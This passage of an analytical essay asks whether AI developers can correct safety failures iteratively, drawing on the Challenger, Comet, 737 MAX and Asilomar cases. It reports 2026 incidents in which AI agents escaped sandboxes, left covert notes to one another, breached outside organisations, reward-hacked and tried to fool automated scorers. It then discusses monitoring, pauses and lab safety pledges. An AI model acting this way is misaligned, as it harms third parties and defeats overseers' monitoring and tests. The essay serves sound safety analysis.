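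The commission itself had some loyalty to NASA. According to Motherboard's *The Challenger Disaster's Minority Report*, other members admired the space programme and did not want to cripple it with criticism, and the chairman complained that Feynman was becoming "a real pain". NASA redesigned the joint but kept the habit that had led to the accident, which was accepting known faults. It continued to accept that foam broke off the fuel tank during launch. In 2003 a piece of foam damaged the wing of *Columbia*, and seven more people died.

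### What independent investigation added to aviation

Iterative correction has worked much better for airliners. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated in 2024 that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977, compared with one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. By this measure, flying became about 39 times safer.

The de Havilland Comet, the first passenger jet, shows how much preventing another accident depended on finding the right cause. A Comet broke up over the Mediterranean in January 1954. The airline stopped flying the aircraft while engineers made dozens of changes to address possible causes, such as fire, and put it back into service in March. Sixteen days later another Comet broke up. This time the airline grounded the Comet until government scientists found the cause. They put a complete aircraft in a tank of water and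 raised and lowered the cabin pressure, as repeated flights would, until metal fatigue tore the cabin open.

De Havilland had tested for fatigue, and its test cabin had lasted for far more cycles than the aircraft that crashed. But engineers had earlier put the same cabin under unusually high pressure, which accidentally made the metal around the windows more resistant to cracking. The company had therefore carefully tested a cabin that differed from the ones in its aircraft. Even perfectly honest staff could have kept making this mistake, because they did not know that the difference mattered. AI developers risk a similar mistake if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

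Independent investigators help partly because they can criticise everyone involved. The US National Transportation Safety Board became fully separate from the Department of Transportation in 1975, so it can criticise the regulator as well as the manufacturer. Under international rules, the purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame, which makes it easier for people to admit mistakes. Investigators publish their findings, so rival manufacturers can fix the same fault.

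The accident figures can't show how much of the improvement came from investigators, because engines, navigation and pilot training also got better. Clear rules also helped. Feynman noted that the US aviation regulator counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure, which preserved the safety margin that NASA had lost.

Even this system can fail when a company is in a hurry. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia after a faulty sensor caused software to push its nose down repeatedly. The US regulator estimated that the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but let it keep flying while Boeing worked on one. A second crash followed in March 2019, and the two accidents killed 346 people. Boeing had been competing hard with Airbus, and the regulator had left much of the safety approval to Boeing's own staff. Investigators had identified the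 software's role after the first crash but had no power to ground the aircraft.

### Biologists who stopped and what they left out

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different species. Paul Berg of Stanford had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in animals into bacteria that live in the human gut, but postponed the experiment after colleagues objected. *A Controversy On Tape*, a history of the debate, recounts that nobody knew whether such organisms might endanger public health.

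In July 1974 Berg and other leading biologists asked researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, one would give bacteria resistance genes that their species did not have, and the other would link the DNA of animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that can carry genes into bacteria. The biologists also urged caution about adding other animal DNA to plasmids.

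The biologists met at Asilomar in California from 24 to 27 February 1975 and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that increased with the risk, including more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside them. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* names James Watson and Joshua Lederberg as opponents of both the pause and any formal declaration, although Watson had served on the committee behind the 1974 letter.

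The US National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into rules in 1976 and later relaxed them as experiments suggested the dangers were smaller than feared. Some outsiders had wanted stricter limits, and that year the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT. Fifty years later, no known epidemic has come from this research. That suggests the critics overestimated the danger, although the precautions may have prevented some accidents.

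Researchers restrained themselves at Asilomar, but they also chose which risks to discuss. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* describes how public debate moved from the ethics of altering human beings to the accidental release of microbes and how to regulate research. Biologists were comfortable discussing laboratory accidents, which they could study with their own methods, but they had no special authority on whether anyone should redesign people.

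They also paid too little attention to weapons. *The Curious Incident of Crick* calls the possible use of recombinant DNA in biological weapons one of the most significant but least studied aspects of the meeting. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) point out in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that an international treaty against biological weapons took effect a month later, so governments were dealing with that danger separately. But the treaty had no inspection system, and precautions in Berg's laboratory could not stop the Soviet Union from secretly building a vast weapons programme that used the new genetic techniques.

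Like Berg's group, the AI employees who asked governments in 2026 to prepare ways of slowing development were insiders who raised the alarm before any disaster. But most of the biologists in 1975 worked at universities, and a single public agency funded much of their research and could enforce the rules. Herbert Boyer, one of the technique's inventors, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. A pause might have been much harder to arrange once many researchers owned shares in such companies.

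### Why these cases give no base rate

Counting how often the builders were wrong is a poor way to judge how often AI researchers will be, because people remember disasters much better than successes. Suppose builders make 1,000 judgements about safety and get 20 of them badly wrong. If historians write about every failure but only 1% of the successes, they will describe 20 failures and about ten successes. A reader would conclude that builders are wrong two-thirds of the time, when the true figure is 2%.

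The opposite problem affects dangers that could end civilisation. If the physicists had been wrong about the atmosphere, nobody would be alive to record the mistake. We therefore only have records of such risks that humanity survived, which may make past judgements about them look better than they were.

It is also unclear what to count. The shuttle could count as one case in which managers badly misjudged the risk, or as 135 decisions to launch, of which 133 ended safely. The list has no natural limit either, and adding vaccines, dams or asbestos could change the answer.

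The features that made correction possible tell us more than the totals do.

| Case | Main source of error | What it shares with AI | What differs from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Igniting the atmosphere | None found | Builders judged in secret whether their work could kill everyone | Known physics let them calculate a worst case |
| Castle Bravo | Knowledge | A large step beyond what anyone had tested | The mistake was obvious within seconds and could not hide |
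| Physical constants | Mostly knowledge | Experts overlooked causes they had not imagined | Others could repeat the measurement at little risk |
| Banking before 2008 | Both | Rivals relied on similar models and profited from optimism | Governments could limit the damage with money |
| Space Shuttle | Mostly incentive | People treated past success as proof of safety, under pressure to keep a schedule | Investigators could trace the failure to a particular part |
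| Commercial aviation | Both, at different times | Companies test their own products and face strong competition | Each accident left the rest of the world able to learn |
| Recombinant DNA | Too narrow a question | Insiders called for restraint before a disaster | Researchers could slow down with less money at stake |

Iterative correction has worked best where accidents were survivable and investigators could examine what was left. An airliner crash can kill hundreds of people, but what investigators learn from it can make thousands of similar aircraft safer. Many AI failures are similar, and the aviation record gives some reason for optimism about those, provided someone independent looks for the cause. Shah and Yudkowsky disagree about whether the first failure of a much more capable system would be survivable, and we can't infer the answer from aviation.

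People therefore tend to choose comparisons that already assume their answer to that question. LeCun compares AI to jet engines, while Yudkowsky and Soares prefer bombs and space probes. It would be fairer to first list the features that seem important in AI, such as whether a failure can stay hidden, and then look for technologies that share them, including little-known ones.

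## How AI laboratories have noticed and handled their own failures

In 2019 Shah said that case studies of how AI researchers deal with problems could change his mind about whether they fix causes or only symptoms. In 2026, AI agents from several laboratories broke into other organisations' systems, and the companies published enough about some of the incidents for us to use them as case studies. For each, we can ask who noticed first, how long it took, whether the company fixed the cause, and whether the problem came back.

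### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI traced the behaviour back to May in its technical report on the incident. On 8 May, during a training run, an agent received a task that depended on online files. OpenAI had blocked the agent's internet access, which unintentionally made the task impossible. The agent kept trying, and it tried and failed to get out through a piece of internal software. Within a week, other agents were using the same software to leave notes asking one another for files. By 26 May agents had reached the internet, and at about that time a team at OpenAI saw both the notes and some of the forbidden internet access.

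A month later, agents taking a test of hacking ability gained administrator control of the software. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. The staff who responded identified the test and found that the agents were using the software as a message board, but the people on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. The activity continued until 4 July, when it overloaded the software. This time the responders saw how much control the agents had gained. OpenAI took the software offline, blocked the routes the agents had used, told the software's maker about the flaw, and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. The next day agents found another way onto the internet and built a new message board.

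The July repair closed particular routes but left the causes in place. The agents still had tasks they couldn't solve honestly, and they still had the habit of looking for a way round them. OpenAI had trained some of these agents during the weeks when the earlier message board existed. A later model may therefore have done the same thing in July partly because it learned from the failure that nobody corrected in May.

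Part of the problem was that information did not reach the people who needed it. Some staff knew about the message board on 27 June, but OpenAI says that on 5 and 6 July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know it existed or realise how important the communication was. NASA had a similar problem with the shuttle's O-rings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI says, more mildly, that in hindsight some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

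Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack before OpenAI did. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it announced on 16 July that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent, and it reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing whose agent it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about another run of the hacking test. The following day its staff found stolen credentials that matched ones Hugging Face had already replaced. OpenAI recognised the agents as its own nine days after the attack began, and about eight weeks after the first forbidden internet access that its staff had seen.

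### What OpenAI found when it looked for causes

Beyond the security flaws, OpenAI's investigation found that most of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were ones no model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks were 198 of the hacking test's 898, or 22%, but made up 93% of the tasks discussed. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer they worked. Persistence is useful when a task has an honest solution, but it may lead a model to cheat when there isn't one.

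Training had encouraged this. In one example, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original and submitted the copy. The training process rewarded it, which made it more likely to cheat again. When OpenAI later reviewed the models' written reasoning, it found that cheating had increased over the training runs behind the incident. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed about the same throughout one of these runs, so monitoring that rate alone would have missed a sharp rise in the more serious kind, such as sharing data.

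OpenAI may still have misunderstood what the agents were after. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test, and OpenAI's August report says much the same. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published the same day, argues that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate correct answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also read the record of their work and reject any answer they had obtained by cheating.

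This affects the remedy. A developer can stop models from stealing answers by putting the answers out of reach, but that wouldn't help if the models already had them. Trying to fool the scorer is also more worrying than stealing an answer, because developers use automated scorers to train models and to judge their safety. The wrong explanation of the Castle Bravo test lasted for decades, and OpenAI and METR were giving different explanations of this attack only six weeks after it happened.

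METR's investigation was also limited. Two of its staff and one researcher from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. They studied about 1,300 records of individual agents, relying heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. As Fortune noted, OpenAI had asked them to look only at the days around the attack. Their scope excluded the events in May, OpenAI's own inquiry and its planned repairs. Their work provides independent evidence about what the agents did, but not about why OpenAI missed the earlier signs or whether its repairs would work. METR has called for outside investigators to examine root causes and planned repairs, according to The Decoder, and accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

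### Incidents elsewhere

The Hugging Face attack was unusually large, but it was not the only incident. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026) describes how an OpenAI agent got into private files on a statistics site for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody found patient records among them. This happened in June, and OpenAI knew about it in August but did not tell the Australian government until September. The delay after August is harder to excuse than the one before it, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. OpenAI may have needed some of the time after August to work out what had happened, but it could have sent a short warning first.

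On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that agents searching US government websites over the summer had also gone beyond their instructions. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that in one case the agents posted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet. Transluce, a research laboratory, separately said that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had tried and failed to hack into a Department of Education site. OpenAI had not confirmed this.

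Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. OpenAI's disclosure earlier that month may have prompted other companies to check their own records. Muncaster (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, reported in September that Anthropic had found a fourth case. Either the company missed it in July or the problem had recurred, and both possibilities cast doubt on the claim that its first review had dealt with the matter.

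Meta and Google reported similar cases involving Irregular, an outside company that tests AI models. Outside testers can therefore cause incidents as well as discover them. In October, agents in an alignment evaluation by another outside tester, Trajectory Labs, probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports that the agents reached no private data.

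Individual incidents can't show how often such behaviour happens. In a study by the UK AI Security Institute, agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8%, according to Cross (2026), *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*. This is a short trade-news article and so a fairly weak source. The rate in ordinary use could also be much lower, since researchers design these tests to draw out bad behaviour.

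OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack the result of "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The attack may have been rare, but The Straits Times reported in October that OpenAI had since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Many of these incidents were probably minor, and a company that runs a huge number of agents will see even unusual behaviour fairly often. But with so many organisations affected, a single rare coincidence is unlikely to explain all the incidents.

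Outsiders often learn about incidents late and learn little about their causes. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports on Manifold Security's review of 59 publicly reported incidents from July 2025 to September 2026. Manifold works on AI security, so it benefits from concern about the subject. The median time from an agent's first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12% gave the exact model and version. OpenAI did much better in the Hugging Face incident. It disclosed its role ten days after the attack began and published a detailed report five weeks later.

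### Pauses and repairs

After the attack, OpenAI stopped all work with the model mainly responsible for it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when it published this on 18 August. OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*.

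OpenAI also changed its rule for stopping work. On 27 June, the staff on call let a suspicious run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, when a monitor reports that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. This corrects the June mistake more directly than any software patch, because staff no longer need proof of danger before they act. The monitoring takes a lot of computing power, which OpenAI estimates at roughly 20% of what the monitored model activity uses.

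OpenAI says that its new monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that its agents were over 100 times less likely to attack other systems during the hacking test when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. These results are encouraging, but they come from OpenAI's own tests, and OpenAI designed the new monitors after it knew what the agents had done. A better test would use a kind of misbehaviour that the monitors' designers had not seen.

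The second pause began on 20 September, after the configuration error that let a research model onto the internet. OpenAI noticed quickly this time. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that its own testing agents found during the pause that they could still escape their sandboxes, move between systems, reach the live internet and communicate when they were supposed to be isolated. Agents had done all of this in July, so the hardening in August had not been enough. After resuming training, OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which is a weaker claim than saying there was no route.

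OpenAI had also started to make a more basic change, moving training and evaluation into an "offline world", as *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes. In July, the agents had exploited software that gave them limited access to outside material. If the agents have no live internet connection, staff no longer have to get every restriction on that connection right. But this does not remove the agents' tendency to cheat, and in November OpenAI still did not fully rely on alignment.

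Anthropic also slowed down. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, it said it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. The six-week delay that Amodei announced in November was in addition to this.

Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits OpenAI had set for it. OpenAI therefore found the failure before the model could harm anyone outside the company. But withholding one model does not remove the cause, and GPT-6.2 Astra's alignment results in November were mostly no better.

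There has also been some progress on alignment itself. In an Anthropic study from August 2026, AI systems that carry out research themselves reduced ten alignment failures chosen as targets. This supports Shah's expectation that AI can speed up safety research. But nobody can target a failure they don't know about, and a failure may become less frequent while its cause remains.

| Case | Who noticed first | How long it took | What the response fixed | Whether it recurred |
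|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hugging Face, though OpenAI staff had seen earlier signs | Nine days for OpenAI to recognise its agents; about eight weeks from the first signs | At first a few routes out; later containment, monitoring and some training methods | Yes, two days after the first repair and again in September |
| OpenAI agent enters Medicare portal, June 2026 | OpenAI, by August | About two months, then up to another month to tell the government | Unclear | Agents also went beyond their instructions on US government sites that summer |
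| Anthropic models breach three organisations, from April 2026 | Apparently Anthropic | Up to about three months | Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests and riskier training | Anthropic found a fourth case by September |
| OpenAI research model reaches the internet, 20 September 2026 | OpenAI | Apparently the same day | The configuration error and other routes out | OpenAI's own tests found more routes before training resumed |
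| GPT-6.1 Astra exceeds its limits in tests, September 2026 | OpenAI | Before release | OpenAI withheld the model, which did not remove the cause | A successor came out in November with similar results on most alignment tests |

### When experts reverse their advice

All of these failures left some visible evidence, but the effects of a decision about training data can be much harder to see. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Shah gave the example of whether to train models on writing about alignment. Experts first favoured including it and later wanted to filter it out.

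Shah used this to argue that companies should not make firm promises about their methods. A company that had promised to include the material would have had to break its word or keep doing something it now thought harmful. On this reading, the reversal is a success, because researchers thought of a danger and changed course without waiting for a disaster.

But Shah's reasons concern what models might do with the material, such as getting around safeguards, and he doesn't describe an experiment that settled the question. If people changed their minds mainly because they found new arguments more persuasive, another argument could change them back. The original reason for including the material, that it would help models with alignment research, still has some force.

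The right policy may depend on details that both slogans leave out. In its report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI says it is adding more alignment data early in training, including material on safe reasoning and the risks of unauthorised access. This is compatible with Shah's view, because examples of good behaviour differ from research papers about how models deceive people. Someone still has to sort the texts into these two groups, and some will belong in both.

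Researchers could test the question by training pairs of models that differ only in whether they saw this material. Small models would be practical to train, but they might not be capable enough to use what they had read about safeguards, so the results might not apply to larger ones. The example shows that experts were willing to learn but knew less than their earlier advice implied. An outsider can reasonably follow their current advice, but should expect some of it to change.

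### Learning or repeated surprise

Someone who trusts the laboratories can find a lot of support in this record. Failures that did limited damage came before any catastrophe, as Shah and Christiano had predicted. OpenAI published embarrassing details, gave up computing power and time, and traced the behaviour to its own training methods. It also began to respond faster. There was no effective response for weeks after the first signs of trouble in May, but training stopped almost at once after the September incident. People who expected companies to patch the visible fault and carry on were right about the first week of July but only partly right about the months that followed.

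Sceptics can reply that similar failures kept happening. OpenAI itself says that models have long found ways to earn rewards without doing the intended task, and that every leading language model does this. Its researchers wrote about the problem a decade ago. The company says it has patched the vast majority of the tricks it has seen, but each patch removes one trick, and more capable models find new ones. A researcher who had taken MIRI's side in 2017 might say this happens because developers don't understand why their systems behave as they do.

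Insiders also have to be willing to report problems, and events at OpenAI in autumn 2026 may have discouraged them. OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who had worked on monitoring its models. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that the company accused them of breaking clear rules on handling sensitive information. The researchers disputed this and said they were never told in writing what they had mishandled. In a letter quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings*, they warned that such dismissals were "chilling the open culture" at the company. OpenAI denied firing anyone for raising concerns. Even if OpenAI is right, an employee who sees something like the June alert may now be more hesitant to pursue it, especially with anyone outside the company.

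The evidence supports some parts of Shah's claim more strongly than others. Laboratories have become better at noticing failures and containing their agents, and they have identified some causes in training. They haven't shown that they can remove those causes, and OpenAI's reliance on sandboxes suggests that it doesn't think it has removed them.

The two sides also disagree about how many faults remain undiscovered. Ecologists have a method that could help. They catch some fish, mark them and release them, then see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose a company's staff find *a* flaws, outside testers independently find *b*, and *c* flaws appear on both lists. The estimated total is

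N = a × b / c.

If staff find 20 flaws, outsiders find 10, and 5 are the same, the estimated total is 40. Together they have found 25 different flaws, so about 15 remain undiscovered. If 9 of the outsiders' 10 flaws had already been on the company's list, the estimated total would be about 22, and about one flaw would remain undiscovered.

The estimate is too low if both groups search in similar ways, because they will tend to find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones. It also leaves out problems that neither group could recognise. But companies could publish the number of flaws both groups found along with the number of new ones, which would give outsiders a much better idea of how thorough the first search was.

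### What survivable failures can show about more capable systems

The 2026 incidents show that training can reward cheating without anyone noticing, and that agents may help one another cheat even when developers intend to keep them apart. Neither problem depends on a model being superhuman. Some of the agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and joined in anyway, according to METR, so clearer instructions alone might not have stopped them. None of this shows that the agents wanted power for its own sake or had plans that lasted beyond the test.

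We can also learn more from the failures than from later successes. Monitors that miss agents making little effort to hide from people will probably miss agents that hide well, but monitors that catch clumsy agents may still miss careful ones. OpenAI found that its models were very open about their deception in their written reasoning, and that they mostly tried to fool automated graders rather than human reviewers. In early July they also gave themselves away by overloading the software they were using. Shah had expected early deception to be this clumsy. A model trying to hide from people would avoid leaving such evidence, so the incidents can't show whether the new monitors would catch it.

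They also don't show that people could stop a more capable system. Hugging Face caught and contained the attack, but METR found that activity also fell because many of the agents' test runs ended on 12 July. METR doesn't know why so many ended at about the same time. If agents had copied themselves to computers elsewhere, ending the test runs would not have stopped them.

Iterative correction also has to be quick enough:

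time to notice + time to repair < time until a failure is no longer survivable.

Fifty-five days passed between the first internet access on 26 May and the day OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face. Another 73 days passed, with a further incident, before OpenAI resumed training behind stronger defences on 1 October. During those 128 days, before it had finished repairing the defences that had failed, OpenAI also developed its next, more capable system, Astra, which it believed might have critical hacking abilities.

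OpenAI will probably respond faster next time, because it has better monitors and clearer rules. But if AI speeds up research as Chan and colleagues fear, more capable systems will also arrive sooner. Laboratories could measure their response time, the left side of the inequality, with secret drills. A small team would set up a misbehaving agent and record how long everyone else takes to find and stop it. Nobody has a comparable way to measure the right side.

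## Commercial pressure, changed commitments and outside checks

A company may release a dangerous AI model because its researchers do not know about the danger, or because they know and somebody overrules them. The two problems need different remedies. The Comet's engineers did not know that their test cabin was unusually strong, so protecting whistleblowers would not have saved the aircraft. The engineers who warned against launching *Challenger* had the evidence but lacked the power to stop the launch.

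At an AI company the two problems are hard to separate, because commercial pressure also affects how much researchers can find out. Shah told 80,000 Hours that companies want to release a finished model as soon as they can. Staff who must complete a test before the launch therefore have a strong incentive to make it quick. They can ask for a limited amount of extra time, but a team that runs out may honestly report that it found nothing wrong.

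### How pressure acts on sincere people

A laboratory's staff can become more optimistic than the rest of the field without anyone lying or changing their mind. Suppose, as an invented example, that half of 100 researchers put the risk of catastrophe at 5% and half put it at 40%, for an average of 22.5%. If 80% of the optimists but only 20% of the worried half would take a job at a laboratory, it can hire 40 optimists and ten worried people, whose average is 12%. If 5% of the optimists and 20% of the worried people then leave each year, the average falls below 10% after three years. A company known for safety may attract worried people instead. But anyone who asks a laboratory's staff about the risk should also find out who turned down jobs there and who left.

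Competition can make a whole industry move faster than anyone in it would like. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* summarises an essay in which Amodei notes that leading American AI companies are often only a few months apart. A manager who delays a model by three months may therefore lose the lead, along with some of the revenue that pays for safety research. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode has criticised Anthropic for saying "you can't do safety from second place". Yet Mowshowitz's review of the November essay points out that Amodei accepts that a company in second place can still persuade others to adopt better practices.

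Companies also compete for staff, which can help safety. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they rejected which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz worries that some recruits name whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. The method also covers only practices that job candidates know about, which excludes most of what happens during training.

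Managers then decide what to release. If Shah thought a Google model was unsafe, he would tell his manager, Anca Dragan, who could recommend against the launch. Dragan also helps lead the later stages of Gemini's training, which gives her more influence than a safety specialist would normally have, but also a stake in the model's success. At Anthropic, staff experts write the risk assessment, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether it is good enough.

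Shah doesn't want his team to have a veto. He thinks a company works better if safety staff give decision-makers accurate information than if they treat them as opponents. This approach is reasonable when the decision-makers weigh the risks roughly as the public would, but it doesn't help when an honest chief executive understands the risk and thinks it is worth taking, while the people who would bear most of it disagree.

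### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic tried to limit its own freedom to make such decisions. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) publicly committed to a framework for preventing catastrophes, such as a model directly causing thousands of deaths. The company would apply stricter safeguards to more capable models and wait to build a model until it could meet the required safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called this commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

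Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Anthropic (2026) said the old policy had succeeded in some ways. It had led the company to build better filters against help with chemical and biological weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months. But Anthropic gave three reasons for changing the policy.

One was that nobody could tell exactly when a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a longer trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models come out before they finish.

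Anthropic also said that governments had been slow to act on safety and had become more interested in competitiveness and growth. Its third reason was that a single company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards. It cited a RAND study that found that protecting a model's weights against the most capable state hackers was currently impossible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Firstpost reported that Anthropic had told Business Insider that "heightened competition" was part of the reason.

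In place of the pledge, Anthropic now sets nonbinding public goals, grades its own progress, and publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It also recommends stricter safeguards for the whole industry but does not promise to follow them alone. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, stresses in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company did not lower any safeguard already in place.

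In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model in some circumstances. The term covers models that could replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or whose research contributions plausibly help double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong case for safety. It will also wait if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk and it has not yet matched them.

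Neither promise applies if several rivals are a few months behind and at least one is careless, which may be the most likely situation. This follows from Anthropic's argument that if a careful company stops alone, a careless one may take the lead. But it leaves the public without a promise when the pressure to continue would be strongest.

The timing made critics more suspicious. Two weeks before it released version 3.0, Anthropic said that its latest model did not cross the policy's threshold for AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). It therefore dropped the pledge when the pledge was about to become harder to keep. That is also when it would have learned most about the pledge's flaws, so the timing doesn't show which reason mattered more.

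In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who closely follow the company thought it had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no laboratory's safety promises were worth anything. Defenders reply that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might relax key commitments if competitors did not adopt similar ones. However, some critics remember Anthropic employees telling them that the policy was binding. Anthropic kept within the written terms, but people who relied on the impression that it could not relax them have a fair complaint.

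After dropping the pledge, Anthropic clarified in April that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and in November it delayed its next training run. Under the old policy, an outsider could ask whether Anthropic had met a condition it had set in advance, but in November the company itself decided when to delay, for how long and by what standard. Its shares rose on the news, so the delay does not show what Anthropic would do if investors objected.

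### Whether promises are worth having

Shah would not ask laboratories for firm promises. He argues that best practice changes too quickly, as it did for alignment writing in training data, and that a company that wants to get out of a promise will find a way. Months before version 3.0, he observed that Anthropic had removed some of the policy's strong wording, and he thought most of the changes were improvements. He trusts Google's statements more than Anthropic's or OpenAI's because Google is "very paranoid about commitments" and makes fewer of them. He works for Google, but one can check his claim by comparing each company's promises with its later conduct.

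His first argument is stronger against promises about particular training methods than against the pledge to pause. That pledge mostly set out what Anthropic's safeguards had to achieve and left the company free to change how they achieved it. The thresholds did cause trouble, but a company can allow for this when it makes a promise by naming someone to decide unclear cases, and that person need not work for the company.

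The second argument is harder to answer, because Anthropic did withdraw its promise. Even so, the promise seems to have changed the company's behaviour for more than two years, since Anthropic says the policy made it develop stronger safeguards. A voluntary promise may change what a company does at first without being a reliable guide to what it will do later.

Shah would prefer people to judge companies by what they do. Amodei and Calvin have argued about Anthropic on roughly these terms. Amodei mentions Anthropic's decisions to delay its Mythos model, to refuse sales to Chinese companies and to filter biological questions aggressively. Calvin cites deals for $500 billion worth of computing power, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and the loss of the pledge. Mowshowitz agrees that Amodei's examples were costly to the company, though he thinks circumstances left it little choice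 in several of them. Both lists can be accurate, but readers would need to know what else each choice involved to weigh one list against the other.

### What outside evaluators can see

Shah would prefer that companies let a few knowledgeable outsiders spend a long time inside them and publish what they find. METR has done more of this than almost anyone. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared unredacted drafts of its argument that two of its models posed a very low risk of sabotage. METR said at the time that its methods would not hold up against a developer who tried to game the review.

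METR has been willing to criticise. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the risk, because of its size and wording and because people struggle to answer such questions accurately. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of AI greatly speeding up research before it could replace researchers.

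METR then got much deeper access. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of their findings. They saw measurements from training, test results for unreleased models and the company's forecasts, and interviewed people there. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

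Readers cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR was allowed to disclose that it had relied on redacted evidence, and it described the important redactions in general terms. It acknowledged that the public has to depend on its judgement far more than is ideal. Readers therefore have to defer to the evaluator instead of the laboratory, which is an improvement only if the evaluator is competent and independent.

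Two weeks later, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reported that Anthropic had activated part of its scaling policy. The article is a weak source because it is an AI-written Swedish summary of a Financial Times story. Anthropic may have been responding to METR or to newer models.

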